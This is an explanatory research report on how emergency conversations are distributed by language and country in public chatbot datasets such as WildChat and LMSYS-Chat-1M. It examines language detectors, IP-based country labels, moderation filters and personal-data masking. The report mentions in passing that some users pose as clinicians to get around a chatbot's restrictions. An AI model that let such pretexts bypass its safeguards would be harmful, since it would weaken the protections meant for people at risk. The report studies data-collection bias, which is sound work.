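# Languages and regions of emergency conversations in public chatbot datasets

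## What the datasets record and what counts as an emergency conversation

A public chatbot dataset is a released collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot. Companies such as OpenAI hold far more conversations but keep nearly all of them private, so outside researchers rely on a few public collections to study what people ask, write tests for new models and train them. The best known are WildChat, collected by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and LMSYS-Chat-1M, collected by a group at the University of California, Berkeley and several other universities. A small part of these conversations probably comes from people in an emergency. Nobody appears to have published a count of them by language and country, so the evidence consists of totals for whole datasets, calculations from those totals, and inference.

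A woman in a Sudanese city under shelling might ask a chatbot in Arabic how to stop her brother's seizure. Ali, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* that 37% of Sudan's health facilities do not function, and that volunteers there turned to chatbots when the war cut them off from human experts.

For her question to reach a public dataset, she would need a charged phone and a connection. During the months when researchers were collecting conversations, she would have to use their web page instead of the ordinary ChatGPT app, and accept a consent notice while her brother convulsed. The conversation would then have to pass any filtering before release. For anyone to find it later as an Arabic message from Sudan, software would have to recognise the language and match her internet address to the right country.

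### How conversations enter the datasets

| | WildChat | WildChat-4.8M | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where people chatted | Hugging Face Spaces | Hugging Face Spaces | The group's own website |
| Collection dates | April 2023 to end of April 2024 | April 2023 to July 2025 | April to August 2023 |
| Consent | Opt-in notices | Opt-in notices | Terms of use |
| Conversations released | About 1 million | 3.2 million | 1 million |
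| Language label | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Country label | Yes | Yes | No |

Ai2 collected the WildChat transcripts through two free chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, part of a website where machine-learning developers share models and data. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on its GPT-4, and neither required an account. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026), visitors had to consent twice, and the second notice read: "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared."

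Along with the text, the release contains the time, a language label, the user's country and state, and a hashed IP address. The hash is a code that replaces the internet address, so researchers can link conversations from the same address without learning it. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) took the language label from lingua-py, a program that guesses the language of a text, and the country label from GeoLite2, a database that matches internet addresses to places. Both labels are therefore estimates, and users were not asked where they were.

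WildChat-4.8M extends the same collection to 31 July 2025. The "4.8M" in its name refers to the full collection. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) explains that the public version has 3.2 million conversations because the makers removed 1.54 million that they had labelled toxic. About 759,000 of the public conversations also appear in the first release, so adding the two releases would count those twice. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) dates the earliest conversations to 9 March 2023, while Ai2 gives 9 April, so one of the dates is probably a mistake.

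A more serious problem is that part of the larger release does not come from people chatting. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes late in the period and traced them to prompts that repeat one template for jobs such as translation. They excluded everything from September 2024 onward from their main analysis. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* applied a filter for repeated wording to about 1.02 million English conversations, which left only about 248,000. Any rate of emergencies per million conversations will be too low if the million includes this traffic.

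*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) collected conversations from a free website with 25 models, where visitors could talk to one model or compare the answers of two. Almost half the conversations are with a single version of Vicuna, an open model that the site offered by default. Visitors did not register, and they consented by accepting the terms of use. Each released record has an identifier, the model's name, the text, a language label and the output of OpenAI's moderation filter, which flags sexual, violent, hateful or self-harm content. The records have no country field, so although a conversation may name a city, the dataset as a whole cannot be used to answer questions about regions. The language label is a poor substitute because a message in Portuguese, one of the dataset's five most common languages, could come from Brazil, Portugal or Mozambique.

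Neither site is an obvious place to go for help, since a person with a bleeding child, for example, will most likely open whatever chatbot is already on their phone. Ai2 describes WildChat's users as mostly developers and others connected to the IT sector. Hicke and Tomlinson found that even occasional WildChat users behaved most like the heaviest users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, with a lot of programming and creative writing and little shopping or travel. Visitors to both sites also knew that others might read what they wrote, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) warns that this may have changed their behaviour.

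Anonymity and free access could, however, make some emergencies more common in these datasets. Ai2 notes that an anonymous service may draw out conversations that people would avoid on a platform with registration. These could well include conversations about suicidal thoughts. Gupta and colleagues suggest that free access without a login may have attracted people with low incomes or people in countries that ban ChatGPT, but this is a guess because the users are anonymous. On balance, it seems likely that medical, disaster and war emergencies are rarer in these datasets than in ordinary chatbot use. It is unclear whether mental-health emergencies are rarer or more common.

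### Emergency conversations and conversations about emergencies

An emergency conversation is one in which the user, or someone the user is trying to help, faces acute danger and the answer could affect what happens within minutes to days. This includes a question about a seizure in progress but not one about whether epilepsy runs in families.

Emergency conversations fall into four categories: medical emergencies, such as seizures, poisoning, heavy bleeding and a birth without a midwife; mental-health emergencies, such as suicidal intent and self-harm; disasters, such as floods, earthquakes and fires; and violence or war, such as shelling or an abusive partner in the next room. Some conversations fit more than one category. The seizure in the Sudanese city is a medical emergency that the war has made worse, so anyone counting has to decide where to put it. Sorting by the danger the user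 asks about would make it medical, but the count would then leave out the war.

Researchers have worked harder to define mental health emergencies than other kinds, and their definitions differ slightly. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) define a crisis as a moment when distress overwhelms a person's capacity to cope. They collected written accounts from 53 people in the United States who had turned to a chatbot at such a moment, often because they could not reach a professional or feared burdening someone.

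*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal et al., 2025) puts more weight on urgency. It defines a crisis as an acute, time-sensitive state that may need immediate support, and it sorts messages into suicidal ideation, self-harm, anxiety crisis, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, risk-taking, or no crisis. But its examples of an anxiety crisis include a user who had a panic attack in class. The attack is over, so this would not be an emergency conversation without some further sign of danger. A count based on the six crisis categories would therefore probably overstate the number of emergency conversations.

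A conversation about an emergency mentions a disaster, a war or a suicide, but nobody in the conversation is in danger. For example, a novelist may ask how a medic would treat a gunshot wound, or a student may ask for an essay on an earthquake. These requests can contain the same words as a real call for help.

WildChat contains a lot of writing of this general kind. Zhao and colleagues classified a sample of its English prompts and put 61.9% of them under creative or assisted writing. That figure covers every subject, so the share that mentions danger is unknown, but it means a search for "suicide" or "bomb" would return many stories and drafts.

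Gupta and colleagues later checked the narrower category of fiction. They used a language model to classify English conversations in the first release by their opening exchanges. In a sample of 300 that the researchers also classified themselves, they agreed with 97% of the model's fiction labels. The model classified 34% of about 573,000 conversations as requests for fiction. Just 2% of the users who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of those conversations, and when the researchers counted only one conversation per user, the share fell to 7.1%. The 34% figure is the relevant one for someone searching the dataset for emergencies, because a search returns conversations rather than users.

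Their work also gives a reason to distrust keyword searches. A search for "story", "dialogue", "script" and "scene" found 200,334 conversations, close to the 195,271 that the model identified, but the two sets overlapped by only about half. A keyword count of emergencies could likewise look plausible but consist largely of the wrong conversations.

People who are really seeking health information can be carefully separated from other users, at least in English. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) started with roughly two million conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and dropped everything labelled non-English or toxic. A language model then removed material unrelated to health, along with academic, fictional and sexual content, which left about 37,000 conversations. A second pass with worked examples reduced these to about 16,000, and hand checks, the removal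 of duplicates and a final relevance test reduced them to 11,000. On a test set, a human expert agreed with 85% of the model's decisions to keep a conversation.

Most of those 11,000 are probably not emergencies, since questions about treatments and lifestyle are the most common requests. For some, the text doesn't show whether there was an emergency. Paruchuri and colleagues mention a user who wanted to carry out a medical procedure on their own child at home, which could have been an emergency or just a bad idea. They also found it hard to tell patients from students and researchers, and noted that some users pose as clinicians to get around a chatbot's restrictions. Ajmani and colleagues point out that people may express distress through metaphor or hide it because of stigma, so a filter that removes fiction may also remove a few conversations with people in real danger.

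### Language, the user's country and the country of the danger

Anyone counting emergencies by region can easily confuse the language someone writes in, the country they connect from and the country where the danger is. WildChat has estimates of the language and the user's country, while LMSYS-Chat-1M has only the language. Neither dataset has a field for where someone needs help, although that location determines which ambulance service or shelter can help them.

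The recorded language, the recorded country and the location of the danger often agree. The conversation with the woman whose brother is having a seizure would ideally be recorded as Arabic and Sudan, and the danger is in Sudan. In other cases the three match less clearly. The examples of these below are constructed, not taken from the datasets.

A Sudanese refugee in Cairo asks in English about a child who is struggling to breathe. The conversation is labelled English and Egypt. Both labels are correct, and Egypt is where the ambulance is needed, but neither label connects the family to Sudan or to Arabic. Sudanese refugees are a large group; according to Ali and colleagues, 4.3 million people have crossed from Sudan into neighbouring countries since April 2023.

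WildChat records the language and country of each conversation, while LMSYS-Chat-1M records language but not country. If a Ukrainian in Kharkiv whose first language is Russian asked what to do about a gas leak after a strike, WildChat would label the message Russian and Ukraine. A count by country would place it correctly, but a count by language would group it with messages from Moscow. The labels in LMSYS-Chat-1M can't show whether any of its Russian conversations came from Ukrainians.

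The country label can be wrong when someone uses a virtual private network, a service that passes internet traffic through a computer somewhere else. If someone in Iran writes in Persian through a computer in the Netherlands, the country label will be the Netherlands. The Persian text is a clue to the error, but an Iranian living in Amsterdam would get the same two labels. If Gupta and colleagues are right that WildChat attracted people from countries that ban ChatGPT, this error may be fairly common, and a low count for such a country would be weak evidence that its people are absent from the dataset.

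Cleaning the data can add to the difficulty. To remove shared networks, Hicke and Tomlinson discarded every hashed address they could link to more than three countries, states or languages, as well as the busiest addresses. This filter is sensible for a study of individual habits, but it could also exclude a connection in a refugee shelter where residents speak four or five languages.

The last case is a man in Toronto whose mother has collapsed in Khartoum. He asks for help on her behalf in English, and the labels are English and Canada. The software has made no mistake, so a better language detector or address database would not help. Someone has to read the conversation to place the emergency in Sudan, and can do so only if the man has mentioned where his mother is.

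Because of VPNs and relatives abroad, WildChat's country labels are more likely to undercount emergencies in countries at war than to overcount them. People have more reason to hide their location in a country that restricts the internet, and when war scatters a family, the relatives on the safe side of the border tend to have better internet connections. In both cases, the label records a safer country than the one where the emergency is happening.

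## Which languages and countries dominate

English makes up between half and nine tenths of the material in every public chatbot dataset with published language totals. The order of the other languages varies by dataset, and most countries appear to have no published total. The available totals cover all conversations, not just those about emergencies.

### Language shares

*WildChat* has the most useful comparison, a language breakdown of four datasets by turn. A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply, so a conversation with ten turns counts ten times as much as a single question. The four datasets include ShareGPT, about 94,000 conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share, and Open Assistant, a set of dialogues in which people wrote both the questions and the answers.

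| Share of turns | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ShareGPT | Open Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.94% | 78.00% | 92.35% | 56.02% |
| Chinese | 13.38% | 2.46% | 0.19% | 4.08% |
| Russian | 11.61% | 2.77% | 0.00% | 10.25% |
| French | 3.42% | 1.52% | 1.92% | 3.28% |
| Spanish | 2.66% | 2.38% | 0.31% | 17.56% |
| German | 1.30% | 1.54% | 0.32% | 3.87% |
| Other | 14.69% | 11.34% | 4.91% | 4.94% |

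The best datasets to search for emergencies in languages other than English are WildChat, where 47% of turns are not in English, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, where 22% are not. ShareGPT is nearly all English. Open Assistant's mix of languages looks almost as varied as WildChat's, but its contributors were writing examples to train a chatbot, so it is a poor place to look for people in danger.

Most of the languages spoken in recent wars fall under "Other". In WildChat that category contains roughly 388,000 turns, spread across Arabic, Persian, Ukrainian, Burmese, Urdu, Japanese, Portuguese, Korean and dozens more. Some languages in the category may be widely used. Zheng and colleagues, for example, rank Portuguese second in LMSYS-Chat-1M, ahead of Russian, but the table has no row for it. If the ranking by conversation also holds by turn, Portuguese has more than 2.77% of the turns and could account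 for a large part of the 11.34% under "Other", which would leave less for every other language in the category.

Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count*, sampled 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and found that 76.3% were in English. They compare this with the 25.9% English share of internet users estimated by the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. The sample had only one conversation each in Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian. That is too few to estimate each language's share, but a language that made up 1% of the dataset would probably appear about six times in a sample of this size.

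The number of languages in a dataset, which its makers often advertise, is a poor guide to which languages and countries dominate. Zheng and colleagues count 154 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M using the Polyglot detector, while Zhao and colleagues list 65 for the same dataset in *WildChat*. They used a different detector and, at least for WildChat, counted a language only if it appeared in more than 100 user prompts. Even that threshold is low, since 100 prompts are about 0.004% of WildChat's turns. Zheng and colleagues also list 96 languages for an earlier release of 33,000 conversations from their site. Many of those languages were probably counted only because the software misread a few short or garbled messages.

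### Country shares

Among these datasets, only WildChat has a published table of countries, and it names nine places.

| Place | Share of WildChat |
|---|---|
| United States | 21.60% |
| Russia | 15.55% |
| China | 10.02% |
| Hong Kong | 4.62% |
| United Kingdom | 3.79% |
| Germany | 3.58% |
| France | 3.42% |
| Japan | 1.94% |
| Canada | 1.89% |

The nine add up to 66.41%, which leaves about a third for the rest of the world.

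*WildChat* does not make clear whether these are percentages of IP addresses or of conversations. The table's caption refers to the locations of users' IP addresses, which suggests shares of the roughly 205,000 addresses in the release. But the text beside it cites the table to explain where most of the data comes from, which suggests shares of conversations. Addresses seem more likely because the caption is more specific. The average address has about five conversations and some have far more, so a country with a few very active users could have a much larger share of the conversations than of the addresses. Multiplying Russia's 15.55% by a million conversations could therefore give a badly wrong total.

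No fuller table appears to exist. *WildChat-4.8M-Full* (2025), which describes the later, unfiltered release, explains that the country comes from the most common IP address in a conversation, but it gives no totals by country or language. The files include the country field, so a researcher with access could produce the table fairly easily. Until then, the nine published figures give only an upper limit for Ukraine, Iran, Sudan, Syria, Myanmar, Nigeria and Pakistan. If the published table lists the largest places in order, as it seems to, none of the seven had more than 1.89% in the first release.

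Russia, mainland China and Hong Kong together make up 30.19%, although OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in any of them. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024), a study of ChatGPT use in scientific papers, lists all three, along with Macau and Iran, as lacking legal access from the launch in November 2022. Gupta and colleagues suggest that WildChat attracted people who could not use ChatGPT in the ordinary way. The lack of access fits this explanation, but it is still an inference because nobody asked the users why they came.

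Russian and Chinese make up far smaller shares of LMSYS-Chat-1M than of WildChat, which makes the inference more plausible. The LMSYS site was just as open, but it mostly served models from universities and companies other than OpenAI. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 together had fewer than 15,000 of the dataset's million conversations. If people in Russia and China were looking for ChatGPT in particular, they had much less reason to use the LMSYS site.

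Another possible explanation for Chinese is blocked access. *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms* (2024) found that China blocks the LMSYS site as well as ChatGPT. However, the LMSYS block may have begun after August 2023, when LMSYS-Chat-1M ends, and it doesn't explain the gap in Russian.

People in some war zones may have had the same motive. According to *Where there's a will there's a way*, when OpenAI lifted one of its early bans, it kept the ban in territories occupied by Russia, presumably parts of Ukraine. Iranians had no legal access either. Yet Iran is not among the nine places, perhaps because some Iranians connected through servers abroad.

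### The Australian conversations

The country labels could be misleading, as a study of Australia shows. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) found 37,845 conversations labelled Australia in WildChat-4.8M, about 1.2% of the release. English accounts for 60.7% of them, followed by Persian at 11.3%, Chinese at 5.7%, Russian at 4.8%, French at 4.3% and Yoruba, a language of Nigeria and Benin, at 3.1%.

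Ma and colleagues see this mix as evidence that ChatGPT serves a multilingual society. That may be partly right, but Persian has about 4,300 conversations, twice as many as Chinese, although Australia has far more Chinese speakers than Persian speakers. Some of the Persian conversations could come from people in Iran whose virtual private networks run through Australia. A few very active users or an automated job could also have produced them. Counting the hashed addresses behind these conversations would help to separate the explanations. If some do come from Iran, a search for emergencies there would have to include Persian conversations labelled with other countries. The Yoruba figure may partly reflect detector errors.

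The text of the conversations seldom helps confirm the label. Ma and colleagues identified only 1,288 conversations, or 3.4%, that refer to something Australian, such as a university, a law or a company. Of those, 35 concern healthcare, including examples about food standards and supervised injecting rooms.

A country's share of conversations can also be a poor guide to its share of emergencies. In samples of 8,000 conversations per country, Ma and colleagues classified 83.8% of the Chinese conversations as work-related but only 40.9% of the British ones. Few people at work ask about an emergency of their own. About 160 of every thousand Chinese conversations would be unrelated to work, compared with about 590 of every thousand British ones, so China's larger share of the dataset may include fewer emergencies than its size suggests.

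### Newer data

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* counted 2,110,103 conversations in the later WildChat release, after removing duplicates and everything that also appears in the first release. Of these, 1,016,665 (48%) were in English. The English share of the first release was 53%, but that is a share of turns rather than conversations, so the difference may not reflect any change in who was using the chatbots.

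Automated traffic makes the newer figures even harder to interpret. Hicke and Tomlinson found that prompts built on repeated templates make up 39% of WildChat-4.8M. One Russian template, which asks for long descriptions of films and television series, accounts for 33,691 conversations. A Vietnamese template that produces question-and-answer pairs accounts for 21,045, more than half the total number of conversations labelled Australia. Including this traffic in a ranking of languages would add tens of thousands of Russian and Vietnamese conversations in which nobody could be in danger.

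The most common template, with 200,698 conversations, set up a chatbot persona for a group on the gaming platform Blockman Go. It may also have distorted the Australian study. Ma and colleagues report that self-expression, a category that includes small talk and role play, rose from 13.72% of Australian conversations in December 2024 to 60.07% in June 2025, and they suggest that people were growing used to chatbots. But use of this template surged in the same period, and a classifier could easily label its banter as self-expression. It is unknown whether any of these conversations are labeled Australian. Someone looking for mental-health emergencies in those months should check for the template before treating the rise as a sign that more people were confiding in a chatbot.

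Country shares have the same problem. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.83 million users for WildChat-4.8M, where a user is in practice an IP address. The number of addresses has grown ninefold since the first release, while the number of conversations has only tripled. Hicke and Tomlinson saw spikes in new addresses as well as in conversations, so counting addresses instead of conversations would not remove the automated traffic.

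Yan and colleagues also released their own dataset, ShareChat, which covers April 2023 to October 2025. They searched the Internet Archive for conversation links that people had shared publicly from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, and collected 142,808 conversations. English makes up 61.8% and Japanese 18.0%. Every other language is below 3%, including Chinese and Russian, which together make up a quarter of the turns in WildChat.

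After English, the most common language is Chinese in WildChat, Portuguese in LMSYS-Chat-1M and Japanese in ShareChat. Worldwide use can't match all three patterns, so the differences must come largely from how each group collected its data, such as which models it offered and where people heard about the site. ShareChat is unlikely to contain many emergencies, because people choose which conversations to make public, and someone who has asked for help with an overdose has little reason to post the link.

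### How the datasets differ from actual use

Chatbot companies know much more about where people use their chatbots, but they mostly publish rates and rankings rather than each country's share of conversations. Some rough comparisons are still possible.

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) estimates that 24.7% of people in the Global North and 14.1% in the Global South used generative AI in the second half of 2025, with a world average of 16.3%. About four fifths of the people in the estimate live in the Global South, so these rates imply that about 69% of users live there too.

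The United States, the UK, Germany, France, Japan and Canada account for 36% of WildChat, and Russia, China and Hong Kong account for another 30%. The remaining third covers all of Africa, Latin America, South and Southeast Asia and the Middle East, as well as the rest of Europe, South Korea and Australia. The dates and units differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but WildChat very probably under-represents most of the Global South outside China.

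Microsoft's estimates of AI use vary widely by country. Its *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) puts use among people aged 15 to 64 at 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates. Its earlier *AI Diffusion Report* gave 9.1% for Ukraine, which Microsoft attributed to disruption from the war. Ukrainians could therefore be scarce in a public dataset even if it were a representative sample of the world's chatbot users. Microsoft bases the estimates on activity on its own platforms, scaled up to whole populations, and Our World in Data cautions in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) that they are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

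OpenAI's figures cover a different set of people from WildChat's. *From asking to doing* (OpenAI, 2026) ranks 144 countries by messages per person, leaving out those with too little data and those where OpenAI does not operate. Its rankings therefore cannot be used to check WildChat's figures for Russia and China, which supply a quarter of that dataset. For the countries included, the rankings show changes in position but not the total volume of use. Haiti, for example, rose from 91st to 82nd in the first quarter of 2026, but the rankings do not show how many Haitians use ChatGPT.

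The datasets are also becoming outdated for the regions where they already had little data. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that the number of weekly users has grown fastest, relative to July 2023, in Africa, Asia and countries with low scores on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of health, education and income. LMSYS-Chat-1M ends in August 2023. WildChat-4.8M continues until July 2025, but its last eleven months are full of automated prompts.

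Researchers can get conversations from these countries through data donation, in which people export their own chat history and give it to researchers. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) used this method with 1,252 people, 44.5% of them in India, 19.6% in Brazil, 19.4% in Nigeria and 16.5% in Pakistan. None of these countries is among WildChat's nine. The histories come from ordinary ChatGPT accounts, so they include what people asked before they knew a researcher would read it. The researchers also found that WildChat overstates programming by four to seven times relative to a broader sample.

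Donated chat histories also have gaps. The participants came through Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online tasks, and about three quarters of those in India and Pakistan were men. Such a sample is unlikely to include a woman in rural Pakistan who asks a chatbot about heavy bleeding after a birth. People can also choose not to donate a history that includes an emergency.

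## How emergency messages are mislabelled or removed before release

Before researchers download a message, software labels its language, checks it for toxic content, looks for personal details and uses the sender's internet address to assign a country. Some of these steps can delete an emergency conversation, and others can leave it in the dataset under the wrong language or country.

Suppose a man in Port-au-Prince writes to the WildChat chatbot in Haitian Creole that someone has shot his brother Jean in the leg and the bleeding won't stop. He gives their street and a neighbour's phone number, hoping the chatbot can send help, and asks how to tie a tourniquet.

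### The language label

The program that labels WildChat's languages, lingua-py, first identifies the alphabet and rules out every language that does not use it. If several languages remain, it compares runs of one to five characters with statistics for each language and picks the most likely one. *Lingua*'s documentation lists 75 languages, including Arabic, Persian, Somali, Swahili, Ukrainian and Urdu. None of the eight languages below has its own entry.

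| Language | Usual script | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | Ethiopic | None |
| Tigrinya | Ethiopic | None |
| Burmese | Burmese | None |
| Pashto | Arabic | Persian, Urdu or Arabic |
| Dari | Arabic | Persian |
| Kurdish | Arabic or Latin | Persian, Arabic, Turkish or another language |
| Haitian Creole | Latin | French or another Latin-script language |
| Rohingya | Latin, Arabic or its own script | Depends on the script |

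The last column is an inference from how the program works, since nobody appears to have published a test of it on these languages.

No language on the list shares a script with Amharic, Tigrinya or Burmese, so the first step should rule out every candidate and leave messages in these languages with no language identified. The *ChatGPT Key Phrase Tool*, from the marketing agency ROAST, counts the opening messages in the open version of WildChat's first release. "Nolang" is the tenth most common label, with 6,752 of 837,989 messages. Many of these are probably numbers or symbols, but they are the first place to look for emergencies in Ethiopia or Myanmar. Searching the text for Ethiopic or Burmese characters would be quick and would not depend on the label.

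Languages that share a script with others are harder to recover, because the wrong label may look plausible. The program could label the message in Haitian Creole as any of dozens of languages written in Latin script. Much of Haitian Creole's vocabulary comes from French, but the spelling is very different, so the label could be French or a less obvious language. ROAST ranks Maori ninth, with 8,968 opening messages, ahead of Japanese and Korean. Most of these are probably mislabelled, either because they are very short or because they are in languages that the program does not know.

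Dari is a milder case. It is the Afghan variety of Persian, so "Persian" is a fair label, but it groups people in Kabul with people in Tehran.

Newer software would not solve the problem, because *lingua 1.8.0*, the documentation for a later version of the underlying library, lists the same 75 languages. A different detector might help. LMSYS-Chat-1M used Polyglot, which relies on Google's CLD2. CLD2 treats any text in Burmese script as Burmese, according to *Translingual 2.0*, a blog post from the GDELT Project, which monitors news worldwide. Burmese messages should therefore be easier to find in LMSYS-Chat-1M, although the label will also include smaller languages that use the script, such as Shan and Mon.

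The languages that the detection program cannot identify matter much more than the threshold *WildChat* used to count languages, which was more than 100 user prompts each. *WildChat* counted 68 languages, and the program can identify only 75, so about seven fell below the threshold. The threshold affected only the published count, and messages in those languages are still in the files with their labels.

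Short messages can get the wrong label even in supported languages. In the *Lingua* test for German, the program correctly identified 99.7% of sentences, which averaged 111 characters, but only 93.9% of word pairs and 74.2% of single words. The test text came from websites, and people writing in a hurry probably make more spelling mistakes.

No published test of lingua-py on informal messages seems to exist, but *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) tested eight other language detectors. It used F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses messages in a language or wrongly labels others as that language. On the languages each detector supports, scores ranged from 83 to almost 100 for professionally translated sentences and from about 30 to 77 for tweets. The tweets are mostly in closely related languages of Spain and Portugal, which probably exaggerates the drop. When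 unsupported languages were included, scores for languages with little digital text often fell below 30, partly because many detectors do not cover them.

Many people write Arabic, Persian, Hindi or Urdu in Latin letters, especially on a device without the right keyboard. lingua-py will almost certainly mislabel these messages, because its first step rules out all four languages for text in Latin letters. A better detector would solve only part of the problem. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (2025) notes that Hindi and Urdu are easy to tell apart in their own scripts, but in Latin letters they share the same characters and many letter combinations.

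Messages that mix two languages are usually recorded under only one. *WildChat* notes that users commonly switch between languages, but its files have a single language label per message. When Ojo and colleagues tested language detectors on mixed sentences, the best result for naming both languages was 16%, for Basque and Spanish. For English mixed with Hindi, Tamil or Malayalam, none of the five detectors with published results reached 1%. The detectors named one of the two languages about half the time and leaned towards English. A message that describes an overdose in Hindi, with the drug names and doses in English, could easily be counted as English.

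The language label for a whole conversation can introduce another error. According to the *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M* (2025), this label is the most frequent language among all the messages, including the chatbot's. If someone writes in Tigrinya, which the software can't recognise, and the chatbot answers in English, the conversation may well be labelled English. Researchers can avoid this by using the labels on the user's own messages.

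All these errors hide conversations from anyone who searches by language, but they do not delete them. The problem is probably worst for languages missing from the list and for languages that people often write in Latin letters instead of their usual script. Nobody has measured either effect in WildChat.

### Moderation

The message about the gunshot wound also has to pass two moderation filters: OpenAI's tool and Detoxify, an open-source classifier for insults, threats and similar content. If either flags any message from the user or the chatbot, Ai2 leaves the whole conversation out of the open release.

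This rule accounts for the 1.54 million conversations missing from the open version of WildChat-4.8M, or 33% of the full version. The makers have published the number of conversations removed only for moderation and for a benchmark, for which Ai2 reserved 14,743 conversations from the first release.

The rate for individual messages is much lower. In the first release, the two filters together flagged 10.5% of user messages and 6.6% of chatbot messages. Some of the difference may come from changes in traffic, but longer conversations also have more chances to trigger a filter. Among the Australian conversations that Ma and colleagues classified, those about health, fitness, beauty and self-care averaged 3.13 turns, compared with 1.35 for translation. If a person in distress talks to the chatbot for an hour, the conversation is even more likely to contain a flagged sentence, and one is enough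 to remove all of it.

Most of what the filters remove has nothing to do with emergencies. *WildChat* reports that 88.5% of the user turns flagged by OpenAI's tool were sexual. The tool flagged only about 0.05% of turns for self-harm and 0.79% for violence, but many real emergencies would fall into those two categories. A message from someone planning suicide belongs under self-harm, so even a correct flag can cause the conversation's removal. The description of the shooting might count as violence. Detoxify's threat category could include a message that repeats what an abusive partner has just said. For the first release, Ai2 set the Detoxify threshold at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a low setting that flags more conversations.

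The number of emergencies the filters removed is unknown. Losses are probably heaviest for suicide, self-harm and violence, and lightest for floods, births and accidental poisoning, since ordinary descriptions of the last three rarely resemble anything in the flag categories.

The effect by language is harder to predict, since neither *WildChat* nor Zheng and colleagues report the accuracy of OpenAI's tool by language. If the filters work best in English, they would remove a larger share of the English messages about suicide than of the Haitian Creole ones. Low-resource languages could then make up a larger share of the emergencies in the open release than they did before filtering. But a weak classifier can also flag harmless text, so their share could shrink instead.

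The filters may change the mix of languages. English makes up 52.9% of all turns before filtering and 56.0% of the opening messages that ROAST counted in the open version, while Russian falls from 11.6% to 10.0%. The two counts use different units, so the filters may not be the cause. A researcher with access to the full version could settle this by comparing removal rates across languages.

The full version of WildChat-4.8M contains most of the flagged conversations, but access is restricted. According to the *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M-Full* (2025), applicants must explain in detail why they need toxic data, and Ai2 rejects vague reasons such as "for research purposes". A study of suicidal users would presumably qualify. The full version still leaves out 60,854 conversations that OpenAI's tool flagged as sexual content involving minors. There are strong reasons to withhold such material,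 but a child who describes abuse at home could trigger the same flag, and both versions would then omit that conversation.

LMSYS-Chat-1M keeps flagged conversations, including 863 flagged for self-harm and 9,499 for violence, so a conversation about suicide is more likely to remain there than in the open WildChat release. But a researcher who reads only the flagged conversations will probably miss some emergencies. Zheng and colleagues built a difficult test around toxic messages that an earlier version of OpenAI's moderation tool had missed. The newer version scored 0.36 out of 1, while GPT-4 scored 0.71. The tool would do better on ordinary messages.

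### Personal details

People in an emergency have good reasons to give names, addresses and phone numbers, especially if they think the chatbot can call an ambulance. The two datasets treat these details differently.

Ai2 tried to mask personal details using Presidio, Microsoft's software for finding personal information, along with a tool that recognises names and its own rules for English, Chinese, Russian, French, Spanish, German, Portuguese, Italian, Japanese and Korean. If the man in Port-au-Prince had written in French, the software would probably have replaced Jean's name and the phone number with placeholders. A reader could still recognise the emergency from the wound and the question about the tourniquet, but would no longer see the phone number's country code, which could have confirmed that the man was in Haiti. The street might remain, because *WildChat* mentions names, phone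 numbers, email addresses, credit cards and links but not postal addresses.

The masking is less reliable in Haitian Creole. The software may still catch a phone number, which looks much the same in any language, but it is more likely to miss a name. The main danger for languages outside the ten is therefore that private details are published, which could be serious for someone in Myanmar who writes in Burmese about a wounded relative hiding from the army.

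Zheng and colleagues write that they did their best to remove whole conversations containing personal information from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The released text also contains placeholders such as NAME_1, so they seem to have masked at least some names. If they applied the removal rule to the message from Port-au-Prince and the software found the phone number, they would remove the entire conversation. A shorter message with only the question about the tourniquet would stay in the dataset.

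Removing whole conversations could therefore delete some of the clearest emergencies from the dataset. It would also remove some fiction, which is full of names, so the effect on the share of real emergencies is uncertain. The dataset would lose the most conversations in languages where the software detects personal details well, and would expose more private information in the others.

Translation requests are especially vulnerable to removal because they often contain personal information. *Trust No Bot*, a study of what people disclose to chatbots, detected such information in about half of translation queries. A refugee who asks a chatbot to translate a note for a doctor is likely to include a name, a date of birth or an address.

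These effects follow from the rules, and neither group has published how many conversations were affected in each language. A researcher could count them in WildChat, where every conversation has a field that records whether the software masked anything, but conversations removed from LMSYS-Chat-1M left no such record.

### The country label

Ai2 looks up each IP address in the GeoLite2 database and leaves the country field empty if it finds no country. *WildChat* gives no accuracy figures by country, so the error rates for places such as Haiti, Sudan and Myanmar are unknown.

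Some users' IP addresses changed during a conversation, probably because their internet connection changed. Such a conversation is labelled with the country of its most common address. If the man switched from home internet to mobile data during a power cut, both addresses would probably be in Haiti and the label would still be right. If he turned on a virtual private network (VPN) after the first message, the label could change to the United States. Each message would keep its own country, however, so a researcher could notice that the conversation moved from Haiti to the United States within a minute.

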